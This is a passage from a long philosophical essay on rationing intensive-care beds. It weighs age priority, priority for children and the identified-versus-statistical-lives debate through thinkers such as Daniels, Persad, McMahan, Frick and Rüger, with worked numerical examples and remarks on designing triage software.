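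Daniels compares two schemes. One denies several expensive life-extending treatments to everyone over 70 and uses the savings to develop all of them for younger people. The other ignores age, and its budget covers either one of the treatments for everyone who needs it or several by lottery. Daniels thinks a prudent planner would pick the first, because a better chance of reaching a normal lifespan is worth more than a chance of slightly exceeding it. He says he is less sure of this conclusion than of the rest of his theory. Under the first scheme, the 25-year-old and the 50-year-old could have the treatments, but the 80-year-old could not.

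In *Allocating scarce life-saving resources*, Persad and Joffe (2021) apply a similar argument to ventilators and intensive-care beds. They say it is prudent to give one's younger self priority for lifesaving treatment. This seems to put the 25-year-old ahead of the 50-year-old too.

Every conflict like the one between the 30- and 75-year-old has a younger and an older party, so in a stable population a person who lives under the same rule for life is as likely to be one as the other. By putting the younger party first, the planner gains an expected 15 years at age 30 and loses 6 at age 75. A planner who cares about years would accept that trade, but one who cared only about surviving each emergency would refuse it. If the 30-year-old has just 10 years ahead, the planner gains 3 years and loses 6, and prudence probably favours the 75-year-old. Prudence therefore leads to much the same choices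 here as counting life-years. Anderson and colleagues similarly complain that the account gives little definite guidance, because planners would have to fall back on other arguments.

The account does offer an answer to people who compare age priority with racial priority. A racial rule takes from some people to give to others, whereas an age rule applied over a whole lifetime gives each person priority at some ages and not at others. Daniels quotes a description of the elderly as "a minority group we can all hope to join". Supporters of age priority need some such answer, because age's predictive value alone would not justify it. An article in The Conversation noted that men made up over 60% of COVID-19 deaths, but argued that rationing urgent care by sex would be unacceptable however well sex predicted the outcome.

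But the answer fails for people who are already old when the rule begins. The 75-year-old gives up an expected six years and never had priority at 30. Daniels replies that each generation goes without the best available treatments late in life but has better access earlier, even if the treatments change in between. He adds that nobody can forecast technology well, so members of a long-lasting scheme must tolerate some unfairness between generations. The first reply works only if hospitals were already favouring the young decades ago. The second applies only to errors that no one could foresee, but the loss to the first old generation is predictable.

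The transition would also take a long time. The rule would protect someone who is 30 when it begins at once, but would not disadvantage them until they turned 75, 45 years later. Allocation rules seldom last that long. Britain's liver score dates from 2018, and officials are already preparing its replacement. Exempting everyone over 30 at the start would be fairer to them, but the rule would then have almost no effect for decades.

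In *Justice Between Age Groups*, Jecker (2013) reports Daniels's further reply that justice between generations and justice between age groups are separate problems. A hospital that adopts an age rule faces both at once, even if they are separate in theory.

Daniels's planners must also assume they will all live equally long. Jecker cites the philosopher Hugh Lazenby's objection that some people benefit from priority when young and die before they have to give anything up. Davies, in *Ageing and terminal illness*, thinks the assumption of equal lifespans undermines the account's claim to be about prudence. Sá Valente (2023), in *Longevity and Age-Group Justice*, argues that a theory of fairness between young and old must also consider fairness between people with longer and shorter lives. Unequal lifespans seem a weaker argument against age priority than the problem of the first old generation,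 because the people who never have to give anything up are those who die early.

Jecker's own objection is that the veil of ignorance assumes the planner could be any age, but young children and many of the very old cannot plan. Dementia affects fewer than 3% of people aged 65 to 69 and almost 30% of those aged 85 to 89. Healthy planners may underrate life with dementia, and the oldest patients would bear the consequences.

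A single hospital buying its own triage software could not rely on Daniels's argument. He limits it to institutions that distribute care over whole lives in an otherwise just society, and he rules out piecemeal use of age by particular hospitals or doctors. A national health service might be able to appeal to it when designing an allocation system, but it would have to show that the other conditions hold.

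### Whether older patients have had more

Fair innings and whole-life priority both assume that older patients have had more of what matters. By definition they have had more years, but they have had more of most other things only on average. Davies imagines one person whose good health gives them 0.95 QALYs a year and another whose lifelong illness leaves them with 0.60. The first will have had just over 54 QALYs by age 57, and the second will have had 54 by age 90. Whole-life priority, measured in QALYs, would favour the 90-year-old, while an age weight would favour the 57-year-old.

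Williams would address this problem by measuring a fair innings in quality-adjusted years. This widens the gap between social classes, because people in the classes that die younger also spend more of their lives in pain or disability. It also slightly narrows the gap between men and women. But a triage system that used this measure would need to know each patient's class, sex or medical history, and might rank a 72-year-old labourer above a 72-year-old lawyer. Few hospitals would accept that, so age would remain a crude substitute for quality-adjusted years.

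Persad and Joffe draw the opposite conclusion from social inequality. Disadvantaged people are more likely to face death early in life, so putting younger patients first narrows the gap between groups. Davies quotes their figure that 78% of Americans under 21 who died of COVID-19 belonged to minorities. Persad adds that members of racial minorities in the United States died nearly ten years earlier than white people during the pandemic. On this argument, the 25-year-old should come first and the 80-year-old last, as long as younger patients are more disadvantaged.

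Davies replies that injustice also makes lives worse without shortening them. An age rule would put an 80-year-old who has been poor and ill for decades at a disadvantage again, and he thinks compounding an old injustice is worse than making a random error. He concludes that in countries like Britain, fairness over a lifetime cannot justify giving old people low priority, though it might justify giving high priority to people who would otherwise die in childhood.

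The relative weight of these concerns depends partly on who uses the hospital. The figure for deaths under 21 is little help in choosing between a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old, which is presumably a far more common conflict in intensive care. A board could check its own records to see whether its patients under 60 come disproportionately from poor districts and its older patients do not. If so, Persad and Joffe's argument has some force there.

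### Respect for older patients

The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure argues that equal treatment over a lifetime can still leave some injustices between age groups, and that people of different ages must also stand as equals at any given moment, without stigma or domination. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, considers a society where the young always flourish and the old are always miserable, though everyone's life goes equally well as a whole. This seems unjust to him, but less so than comparable cases of race or gender discrimination.

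An age rule could create such a stigma if older people concluded from it that hospitals value their lives less. The reason for the rule makes some difference, since "you have already had the years we want her to have" is easier to accept than "your life is worth less", and only the first follows from the fair innings argument. But the patient goes without the bed either way, and a published table that takes points off everyone over 70 would probably seem insulting whatever its designers intended.

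Jecker has since rejected all age criteria, including those that don't mention age explicitly. *Crisis-care protocols should ignore patients' age, say ethicists* (Donohue, 2022) reports her view that counting remaining life-years is indefensible, because some children in cancer hospitals have short life expectancies and their lives are not worth less. She also rejects fair innings, for much the same reason as Davies. She would accept near-term survival as a criterion, perhaps measured with a frailty scale that can apply at any age, followed by a lottery.

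Jecker's proposal uses age only to predict who will survive the emergency. Near-term survival tends to fall with age, so the proposal would still disadvantage older patients on average, but in the case above it gives the bed to the 75-year-old.

### What each view would have a system do

A hospital that agrees with Jecker would have its system ignore age except as a predictor of near-term survival. The system could not count 20-year survival, since that would implicitly favour the young. It would also need a random draw for patients whose survival prospects are about equal. The full equal-claim view requires a draw even when the prospects differ. A draw would then save fewer lives on average than choosing the patients most likely to survive, and the loss would grow with the difference in prospects.

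Harris's exception works most naturally as a tie-breaker. When two patients have nearly equal survival benefits, the system would give the bed to someone who is clearly not old over someone who clearly is, and would draw lots in other ties. The survival benefits of the 30- and 75-year-old differ too much to count as a tie, so the 75-year-old would get the bed. Few lives would be lost, because the patients' chances of benefiting can differ only by the small amount that counts as a tie. If that is two percentage points, using the tie-breaker a thousand times would lose at most 20 lives on average. It would still seriously affect older patients, who would lose every such tie when a draw would have given them half the beds.

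Whole-life priority requires a weight in every decision, and Persad and Joffe's arguments also point towards one. Suppose that a hospital counts lives and multiplies the 30-year-old's survival benefit by w, but not the 75-year-old's. She gets the bed only if w is greater than 2. With a weight of 1.5, her score is 0.45, which is below his 0.6, so he gets it. The most the hospital can lose by choosing a younger patient is (w − 1) times that patient's survival benefit, so the board can work out the maximum loss before it approves the weight. If the hospital counts life-years, it should be more cautious about adding a weight, because younger patients usually have a large lead already.

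## Deciding whether children should come first

An age weight favours the younger of any two patients, whether or not either is a child. It ranks a 30-year-old above a 60-year-old, and a 3-year-old above a 15-year-old. A children-first rule settles neither case, because all it does is rank patients under 18 above adults. An age weight gives a 17-year-old almost no advantage over a 19-year-old, but a children-first rule always puts the 17-year-old first.

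How many lives a children-first rule would sacrifice depends on how strictly the hospital applies it. An absolute rule would give the bed to a child whose chance of survival would rise by 1 percentage point rather than to an adult whose chance would rise by 50, which means saving 0.49 fewer lives in expectation. Using the rule only to break ties would make very little difference to the expected number of lives saved. Either way, the hospital needs a reason that applies to children in particular, because the general reasons for favouring the young would already put most children ahead of most adults.

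### The complete lives system

One of the best-known proposals for ranking patients by age puts children below young adults. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) recommend a "complete lives system" that combines five principles. It gives priority to the young, to patients with a good prognosis and to saving the most lives, and it uses a lottery to choose between roughly equal patients. In public health emergencies, it also favours people whose work will save others. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the best chance of treatment, while infants and old people get a lower chance.

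Persad and colleagues give two reasons for ranking infants below adolescents. Adolescents have received years of schooling and parental care, which would be wasted if they died. They can also form long-term plans that they need a complete life to fulfil. Persad and colleagues add that the death of a 20-year-old woman is intuitively worse than that of a 2-month-old girl.

In a reply to critics, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010), in *Standing By Our Principles*, explain the shape of their priority curve. Priority based on investment rises through childhood and levels off in young adulthood, while priority for the youngest falls steadily with age. They give investment the stronger weight, but publish no formula. One simple version, which assumes an 80-year life, is

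priority = k × min(a/20, 1) + (1 − a/80),

where a is the patient's age and k is the weight on investment.

| Weight on investment | Newborn | 10-year-old | 20-year-old | 70-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| k = 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 1.63 |

With the heavier weight, the 10-year-old ties with the 70-year-old and the newborn ranks below both. Prognosis would usually raise the children's ranking, since they have more years to gain, and a different curve would give different scores. But Persad and colleagues call their system a framework rather than an algorithm, so anyone who programs it has to choose these numbers, and that choice may decide how a newborn ranks against a 70-year-old.

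The system does not always put infants last. Persad and colleagues would save an infant who could live to 80 over a 20-year-old who would gain only five years, because only the infant has a chance of a complete life.

The philosophers Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar objected that counting investment would favour diplomats and business leaders, because society has spent more on them. Persad and colleagues answer that they count only what everyone is entitled to have received by a given age, such as basic sustenance and education. A poor teenager therefore ranks equally with a rich one. *Ethical Issues in Pediatric Emergency Medicine's Preparation for and Response to Disasters* (Antommaria and Kaziny, 2012) reports a related complaint, that age is a poor proxy for investment and for the ability to plan. Defining investment as an entitlement deals with the complaint about investment, but a hospital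 still cannot tell from a patient's age how well they plan.

In *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*, Millum doubts that wasted investment makes death worse for the person who dies. He compares it to losing everything in the stock market, which leaves an investor no worse off than someone who never had any money. This seems right about the patient. Parents and teachers do lose what they put in, but counting their loss would mean ranking patients partly by their value to others. The argument from plans is better, though it counts mainly against giving infants priority, since a 10-year-old has friends, ambitions and some idea of growing up.

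### How bad death is at different ages

The dispute about infants depends partly on how bad death is for the person who dies. Most philosophers who think death can be bad for that person accept the deprivation account. On this view, death is bad because it takes away the good life the person would otherwise have had, and the more it takes away, the worse it is.

In the *Foreword* to the collection *Saving People from the Harm of Death*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that this makes the earliest death the worst. He points out that if people begin to exist before birth, the worst deaths are those of embryos or fetuses, which many people find hard to believe. He also describes how the choice of account has affected the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the harm done by different diseases worldwide. The study once used age weights that could make an adolescent's death count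 for more than a newborn's. It later dropped them, so that a death just after birth counted as the greatest loss and a death just before birth counted as none.

McMahan's alternative, the time-relative interest account, discounts the life lost when the person who dies has only weak psychological ties to the person who would have lived it. Memories, beliefs, character and intentions link a 20-year-old to herself at 30. A newborn has almost no such links to the adult she would become, so her interest in surviving is weak even though she has the most to lose. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) quotes a formula for such views that multiplies the valuable life lost by a fraction representing the strength of the ties. The deprivation account is the special case in which the fraction is always 1.

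Suppose that a newborn, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old would each live to 80 if saved. The weights in this table are only illustrative.

| Loss from death, in weighted years | Newborn | 10-year-old | 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation account | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Time-relative interests, with full ties by age 5 | 24 (weight 0.3) | 70 (weight 1) | 60 (weight 1) |
| Time-relative interests, with ties growing until 18 | 8 (weight 0.1) | 56 (weight 0.8) | 60 (weight 1) |

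The newborn ranks below the 20-year-old if her weight is below 0.75 (60 ÷ 80), and the 10-year-old does if his is below about 0.86 (60 ÷ 70). Whether the 10-year-old or the 20-year-old ranks first on this account therefore depends on how early the ties form.

Millum thinks these abilities form early. Children recognize themselves in a mirror at about 18 months, feel embarrassment by 2, and begin to understand that they exist over time at 3 or later. He would set the weight close to 1 by age 2 and at 1 by age 5. Anyone who wants a later peak must name something important that 5-year-olds lack and most adults have. If that is long-term projects, the usual candidate, then the deaths of adults who live from month to month would matter less too. This is a strong objection to ranking a 10-year-old below a 20-year-old. Millum is less sure about the details, since nobody has worked out how much each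 ability should count.

Intuition does not settle whether children should come first. In *The badness of death and priorities in health*, Solberg and Gamlund (2016) compare two articles that Ezekiel Emanuel co-wrote. One is the source of the 2009 claim about the 20-year-old and the baby, and the other calls death in childhood "particularly tragic" because children lose more years.

Favouring an older child over an infant is also hard to reconcile with adding up well-being over whole lives. Adler imagines a choice between Ike, aged 1, and Ollie, aged 10, each of whom would live to 70. Ike would gain 69 years and Ollie 60, so if well-being counts from birth, Ike must come first. One way to favour Ollie is to start counting at age 5 and subtract a fixed amount, c, for each person who reaches that age. If each later year is worth 3 units, saving Ollie adds 180 units (60 × 3), while saving Ike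 adds 195 (65 × 3) minus c, ignoring any pleasure before age 5. Ollie comes first if c is more than 15. But with c that high, saving a baby who would live happily to age 8 lowers the total, because the three years after age 5 add only 9 units, which is less than c. Adler leaves open whether to start counting at birth or later.

In triage, the dispute matters mostly for children in their first few years of life. Newborns seldom compete with adults for the same bed, although they may need the same specialist staff. In every row of the table, the 10-year-old loses more than a 40-year-old would, and neither account justifies a sudden drop in priority at 18.

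### Reasons specific to children

Children depend on adults, which makes emergencies more dangerous for them. Antommaria and Kaziny note that young children cannot escape some dangers on their own. Children also breathe faster and closer to the ground, so fires and chemical attacks harm them more easily, and hospitals have fewer services for them. Hospitals can respond by stocking equipment in children's sizes, training staff and keeping families together. But once a child and an adult have both reached the unit, dependence gives little reason to choose the child. An adult with severe dementia is dependent too, and a mother of three has dependants of her own. Dependence is a good reason to help children reach treatment, but it does not support a general rule about who gets the bed.

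Children are also rarely to blame for their illnesses, whereas some adults have smoked or drunk heavily for years. At most, this supports preferring a child to such an adult. It gives no reason to prefer a child to a pedestrian hit by a car or a woman with an inherited disease, and it would count against a 16-year-old who crashed while drunk. The system would also need a record of each patient's behavior, and Persad and colleagues warn that such inquiries can be intrusive and demeaning.

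Parents' claims are harder to dismiss, because few losses are worse than the loss of a child. But adults also have parents, and often partners and children. If grief counted, an orphan would rank below a child from a large family. Solberg and Gamlund similarly object that saving lives only for other people's sake would neglect orphans and people without friends.

Parents have a better claim to a say in writing the rule. Jamison (2026), in *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, observes that young children cannot take part in public deliberation about policies that affect them. He would give caregivers and experts on children's interests a defined role in representing them. A board that consults only patients and members of the public will hear directly from older people but not from 3-year-olds.

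The most promising reason to put children first is that society owes them special protection. Adults decide where children live, what they eat and whether they see a doctor, so adults arguably owe it to them to bring them safely to adulthood. This duty applies to every child, and it would explain why priority should end at a legal age instead of fading gradually. It also doesn't imply that children's lives are worth more, a claim people disagree about. *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L* reports a Hungarian survey of 200 people in which 34% agreed that a child's life has greater value than an adult's and 38% disagreed.

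It is less clear how far the duty extends. A state could owe every child schooling, vaccines and a well-equipped hospital without owing any child another patient's bed. The duty to give children special protection seems strong enough to break a tie, because someone has to go without in any case, but not strong enough to justify a large loss of expected survival.

### What experts advised one hospital

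*Should Pediatric Patients Be Prioritized When Rationing Life-Saving Treatments During COVID-19 Pandemic* (Antiel, Curlin and colleagues, 2020) discusses a hospital system that treated both children and adults. It had two trained teams and eight machines for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which does the work of a failing heart or lungs, and the staff feared a shortage. A children's intensive-care doctor wanted children to have priority because they had more years to live, but some colleagues objected that this would not respect the equal dignity of all patients. The article cites a survey in which 68% of the directors of US paediatric ECMO programmes favoured priority for children, though these directors are hardly neutral because their own patients are children.

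All the commentators thought the hospital could take age into account, but they disagreed about how. Ryan Antiel and Farr Curlin would consider prognosis first, use age as a tie-breaker, and draw lots between patients of about the same age. They appeal partly to a virtue called generativity, the readiness to make way for the people who will replace us. An older patient who gives up a machine may well show this virtue, but a hospital probably cannot exercise it on her behalf.

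Govind Persad and Douglas White would give children some priority, perhaps through a reserve or points, which US lung allocation also uses. They distinguish this from favouring whoever will live longest, which would tend to put rich patients ahead of poor ones. If a 12-year-old and a 90-year-old both had cancer and were expected to die within five years, Persad and White would regard the child as worse off because she has had less chance to live through life's stages.

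Cathy Zhang, Aaron Glickman and Ezekiel Emanuel applied the complete lives system and called the death of a 22-year-old more tragic than that of a 2-year-old. Suppose these two patients have the same prognosis and both need the last machine. The 2-year-old would get it under Antiel and Curlin's tie-breaker or Persad and White's priority for children, but Zhang, Glickman and Emanuel would apparently give it to the 22-year-old. Persad and Emanuel both helped devise the complete lives system, yet they seem to have drawn different rules from it.

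Zhang, Glickman and Emanuel are also unclear about life expectancy. They say triage should ignore long-term life expectancy because individual predictions are unreliable and open to bias, yet they conclude that "Life-years must be considered". The two statements are consistent only if the system counts life-years over a short period, such as the five years they suggest for prognosis. Over five years, a child has no advantage over a healthy adult.

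Carlisle (2025), in *Is It Ethically Permissible to Prioritize Pediatric Patients for Scarce Surgical Resources?*, systematically reviewed the literature and found 27 relevant articles. The arguments for giving children priority included fair innings, the years of life saved, and the fact that everyone ages. Further arguments in some articles were that using age might reduce inequality, or that society already directs other limited resources to people with fewer previous experiences. The objections were that priority is ageist and that children may value the resource less than adults do. Carlisle concludes that age is an important criterion and that priority for children is permissible. But most of the supporting arguments apply just as well to a 25-year-old competing with a 60-year-old, so they support putting the younger patient first and do little to justify a line at 18.

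### Comparing a child with an adult on one scale

Even a hospital that wants only a tie-breaker has to know when a child and an adult are tied. Many crisis protocols have used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse function. Its thresholds suit adults, so it can make a baby seem healthier or sicker than they are. A blood creatinine level of 1.1 milligrams per decilitre, which reflects kidney function, scores 0 on SOFA. In a 6-month-old, that level suggests serious kidney trouble and scores 3 on pSOFA, a version of the scale for children. SOFA also adds a point for a mean blood pressure of 60 millimetres of mercury, which is normal for a baby.

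Paediatric scores such as pSOFA and PELOD-2 adjust their thresholds for age, but their totals are still not comparable with adult totals, because a child and an adult with 8 points each may have very different chances of dying. Antiel and colleagues give hospital mortality among COVID-19 patients in intensive care as 4.2% for children and adolescents and over 50% for adults, although the adult figure comes from an early series of cases around Seattle. Before comparing a child with an adult, a hospital should therefore convert each score into a survival benefit, using records of patients of similar age.

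Disaster triage tools for children, such as JumpSTART, can miss most of the children who need immediate treatment. Antommaria and Kaziny cite a study in which paediatric tools identified between 0.8% and 41.5% of these children. The study measured the tools against the severity of injuries and did not test whether they could identify the children who would benefit most.

A machine-learning model could rate children and adults on the same probability scale, but only if it were trained on data from enough children. Developers and researchers have tested such models mostly on adults, and Ashour and El-Banna's review included only two studies of children.

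Small samples make it hard to check a small difference in survival benefit. If a hospital tests its model on 200 children like the 8-year-old in the opening case and 150 survive, the margin of error around the 75% survival rate is about 6 percentage points either way. That is more than the 5-point difference in survival benefit between her and the 68-year-old. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 such children, and few hospitals treat that many with similar illnesses.

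QALYs raise another difficulty, because adults value the same state of health differently when they imagine a child in it. In the survey behind *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, the answers of 32.8% of respondents implied that the worst state on a standard health questionnaire was better than death for a child, compared with 23.1% for an adult. Respondents also gave higher values overall when they imagined a child. A system that used separate values for children and adults could therefore give children extra QALYs even if nobody had approved a preference for them.

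Until a model has passed separate tests on children, a hospital could have it rank children and adults on separate lists, and a triage committee could choose between the patients at the top of each. Reserving beds for children would avoid most of these comparisons, but someone would still have to decide how many to reserve.

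## Deciding whether an identified person should count for more

In August 2010, a mine collapse in northern Chile trapped 33 men about 700 metres underground. Rescuers brought them up more than two months later. President Sebastián Piñera estimated the cost at $10 million to $20 million, roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per man, and said that "every peso was well spent" (Epatko, 2010, *Chile's Mine Rescue*).

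The mine had lacked much cheaper precautions. The men first tried to escape through the ventilation shafts, but these lacked the ladders that safety codes required, according to Engineers Ireland's *Improbable rescue of Los 33 Chilean miners trapped 2300 feet underground*. DW's *Chile mine rescue* describes the owner's long record of safety violations and accidents, with eight deaths in the previous dozen years. Coverage of the rescue left out the 443 people who died at work across Chile in 2009, according to Global Issues' *Chilean Miners Rescue May Mark a Watershed in Workplace Safety* (2010). The bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, an essay collection by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), opens with the puzzle that companies, the government and international donors had all passed over safety measures that would have been more cost-effective than the mine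 rescue.

The rescue of the 33 trapped miners may still have been justified, because nobody had to choose between the rescue and the ladders. Chile may instead have spent too little on safety. Ladders might even have saved the same men, who were still statistical lives when the mine's owner failed to install any. An intensive-care unit with one free bed does have to choose, because giving the bed to a patient tonight may mean refusing somebody tomorrow. If tomorrow's patient would benefit more, staff need a reason to favour the patient they already know.

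### Comparing claims one at a time

The most developed argument for favouring the known patient comes from contractualism, a moral theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998. On this theory, an act is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and a decision-maker may not add their objections together. One person's death therefore outweighs any number of headaches, because no one person suffers them all.

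Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. The ex post version judges a choice by how people end up. If someone is certain to die, that person has a full-strength complaint, even if nobody yet knows who it will be. Scanlon originally held this view, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. The ex ante version judges a choice by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a 1% risk of death gives someone only 1% of the complaint that certain death would. Johann Frick defended this version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), and Scanlon has since changed his position and credits Frick.

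Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children healthy but fails for 1,000 children whom doctors can already name, because of their genes.

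On the ex post view, the doctors should choose vaccine 1, since some children will almost certainly die with either of the other two. But a parent thinking only of their own child would prefer vaccine 2 to vaccine 1. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 1 is worth 8 to the child and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. This holds for every child, so doctors who choose vaccine 2 can tell each family that they did what was best for that child. They could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children for whom vaccine 3 will fail. Frick would therefore choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 over vaccine 3. Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths, but with vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die".

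The same reasoning favours rescue over prevention. Suppose a hospital can save one patient who will otherwise die, or spend the money removing a 1-in-2,000 risk of death from each of 10,000 other people, about five of whom would otherwise die. If only one of the 10,000 were at risk, almost everyone would agree that the dying patient has the stronger claim, by a factor of 2,000. Frick argues that putting another 9,999 people at the same risk makes nobody's claim any stronger. Since the hospital may not add the claims together, it should save the one patient and let about five others die. That is about four more expected deaths than under the survival baseline.

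A real dispute of this kind concerned AIDS budgets in Africa. In 2009, the bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that spending a limited budget on prevention would do more good than spending it on treatment. "Statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved," they wrote, in a passage that Żuradzki quotes. Frick replied that people who are already ill have a moral priority partly because they are identified, even if treating them saves fewer lives overall. He can accept that all lives have equal worth and still deny that a slightly lower risk of infection gives anyone a claim comparable to a dying patient's. Treatment and prevention conflict less for HIV than for most diseases, because antiretroviral drugs also make patients less likely to infect others. Intensive care rarely has a comparable benefit for anyone but the patient.

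### Where the argument runs into trouble

Frick thinks an identified person's claim can sometimes be outweighed. In his mining example, a company can either rescue one trapped miner, Jones, or reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. He would rescue Jones, even though reducing the risk would prevent two expected deaths. With 1,000 other miners it would prevent twenty, and he concedes that ex ante contractualism then "goes too far". He would add a separate concern for people's well-being, which outweighs the single claim once enough lives are at stake. He gives no exact threshold, so it is unclear whether preventing five expected deaths would be enough.

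A triage system could not apply this without a number. Rüger also finds the addition ad hoc, since ex post contractualists could fix their own awkward cases in the same way. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, goes further, arguing that if concern for well-being gives the right answer whenever claims and numbers conflict, the separate theory of claims seems unnecessary.

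Another difficulty is that the verdict can change when only the available information changes. Rüger supposes that doctors have tested all the children for the gene that defeats vaccine 3, but have lost the results. They still know that exactly 1,000 children will die, but as far as anyone can tell, each child's risk is now 0.1%, the same as with vaccine 2. Frick's view would now permit vaccine 3. Rüger cannot see why losing the results should make the vaccine acceptable, and this objection seems right.

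In Rüger's other, more extreme example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes you choose whether he kills the hostage in the weakest box or injures the other 25, leaving each with a lasting disfigurement that lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualism requires you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 with the killing and 9.52 with the injuries. Every hostage should therefore want you to choose the killing, and ex ante contractualism requires it. Contractualists usually reject sacrificing one life to prevent many minor harms, and doing so seems no better when nobody can see into the boxes.

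Żuradzki objects that the view also makes the right choice depend on how easily the decision-maker could find out who will die. Doctors must treat the affected children as identified if a genetic test is cheap, but may treat them as unknown if it is very expensive. Predictive software could have the same effect in a hospital. Suppose a new model could identify the five people among the 10,000 who will die. Each would then have a claim as strong as the dying patient's, and most contractualists would save the five. The model would not change how many of the 10,000 are expected to die without help, but the hospital would switch from saving one person to saving five. It could also avoid switching by not running the model.

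Ex post contractualism avoids this problem and mostly supports protecting the 10,000. If their risks are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least two will die without protection, and many contractualists favor the larger group when individual complaints are equally strong. Frick's example with 100 miners is less clear, because Rüger calculates only about a 60% chance that at least two would die for lack of the safety work. Even an ex post contractualist might therefore rescue Jones.

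Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes comparing the expected strength of the strongest complaint against each option. Without a further rule about numbers, this would narrowly favour the one patient in the worked example, because that patient's death is certain, while there is a 0.7% chance that none of the 10,000 would die. Rüger finds it highly plausible that two equal claims outweigh one, but a designer would need to know how this applies when claims are only nearly equal.

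Francis offers a more direct solution, which keeps the idea that individuals have claims but lets small risks of death add up. A person's claim counts only if what they might lose is serious enough to compete with the strongest claim on the other side, and it then counts in proportion to its probability. Death is as serious for each of the 10,000 as it is for the one patient, so all their claims count, and together they equal five certain deaths against one. Francis thinks it is surely false that anyone should save one identified Californian rather than 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million.

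This proposal also has an awkward consequence: preventing enough migraines could take priority over preventing the death of one person picked at random from a large population, because each person's risk of dying is tiny. Francis accepts this, and compares it to making in-flight entertainment systems, which probably kills at least one unknown person through air pollution. The problem should seldom arise in allocating intensive-care beds, where patients on both sides of the choice may die, but it could affect how a hospital spends its whole budget.

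### Narrower reasons for favouring the known person

Other philosophers defend a weaker preference that would matter mostly when the numbers are equal. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from the idea that we often owe help to particular people and wrong them if we withhold it. Żuradzki describes a case based on Hare's work in which Alice and one of four other women will die unless you act. You can save either Alice or whichever of the four would otherwise die. Saving Alice greatly benefits one person, while the alternative gives each of the four a moderate benefit by raising her chance of survival from 75% to 100%. Hare thinks you should save Alice because it is better to concentrate a benefit on one person.

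Hare's argument works only if there is no fact about which of the four women would have died. If a gene already determined which woman would die, saving her would benefit her as much as saving Alice would benefit Alice, even if nobody could ever identify her. Żuradzki finds the distinction between determined and undetermined victims morally arbitrary, and a hospital could hardly apply it. Hare also says the obligation to aid two statistical people is stronger than the obligation to aid one identified person, so his principles would favour the 10,000 in the worked example.

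Norman Daniels argues that it matters how concentrated a risk is. On his view, Alice is worse off than the other women because she faces certain death, while each of them faces a 25% risk. Żuradzki replies with a case in which all five people will die without help. You can save Anthony for certain, or save one of the other four without knowing in advance which. Distributing chances fairly would then favour giving four people a 25% chance each over giving Anthony the only chance, so the principle sometimes favours the unidentified person. Hare objects more simply that people want to live, and someone who dies is hardly better off for having had a good chance.

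Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, makes a newer argument from ex post contractualism. In the example, you must either fire a revolver at someone, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is one-sixth of a life either way, but the person in front of the gun certainly exists, and the box may be empty. If you fire the gun and the box turns out to be empty, you have endangered a real person for nobody's benefit. Zameska concludes that you should destroy the box.

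On this argument, being identified matters only as evidence that there is somebody to whom we owe a justification. The argument gives little support to the one patient in the worked example, because there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the 10,000 would die without protection. It applies better to a hospital that is holding a bed for someone who may never come. One may doubt, though, that a careful decision becomes unjustifiable because of a fact that nobody could have known. Zameska also concedes that the view still seems to favour destroying the box if it might contain 100 people, although the expected loss is then 100 times greater. Zameska attributes this to contractualism's general rule against adding up harms, and accepts that it may count against contractualism itself.

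Michael Slote bases morality on empathy. He argues that a fully empathetic person responds more strongly to someone in danger now than to a future risk, so it would be worse to abandon trapped miners than to neglect safety equipment. This explains the public reaction to the trapped miners in Chile well. But people also feel more empathy when they see a face, hear a familiar accent or look at a good photograph, so a hospital that used empathy as its standard would favour appealing patients.

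Verweij doubts that individual claims can justify the rule of rescue, and appeals instead to solidarity within a group. Miners who dig for a trapped colleague show loyalty to each other, and each can expect the same help. Solidarity less clearly favours tonight's hospital patient over tomorrow's, because both usually belong to the community that pays for the hospital.

### Writing the rule and applying it

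Suppose a board is writing an allocation rule for a hospital that serves 10,001 people. One of them, nobody yet knows which, will become the dying patient in the worked example. If each person is equally likely to be that patient, a rule that saves the known patient gives everyone a risk of death of about 1 in 2,000 (5 ÷ 10,001). A rule that protects the others gives everyone a risk of 1 in 10,001. Everyone is better off under the second rule, so ex ante contractualism recommends it, as does the survival baseline. Once the patient falls ill, however, ex ante contractualism recommends saving that patient.

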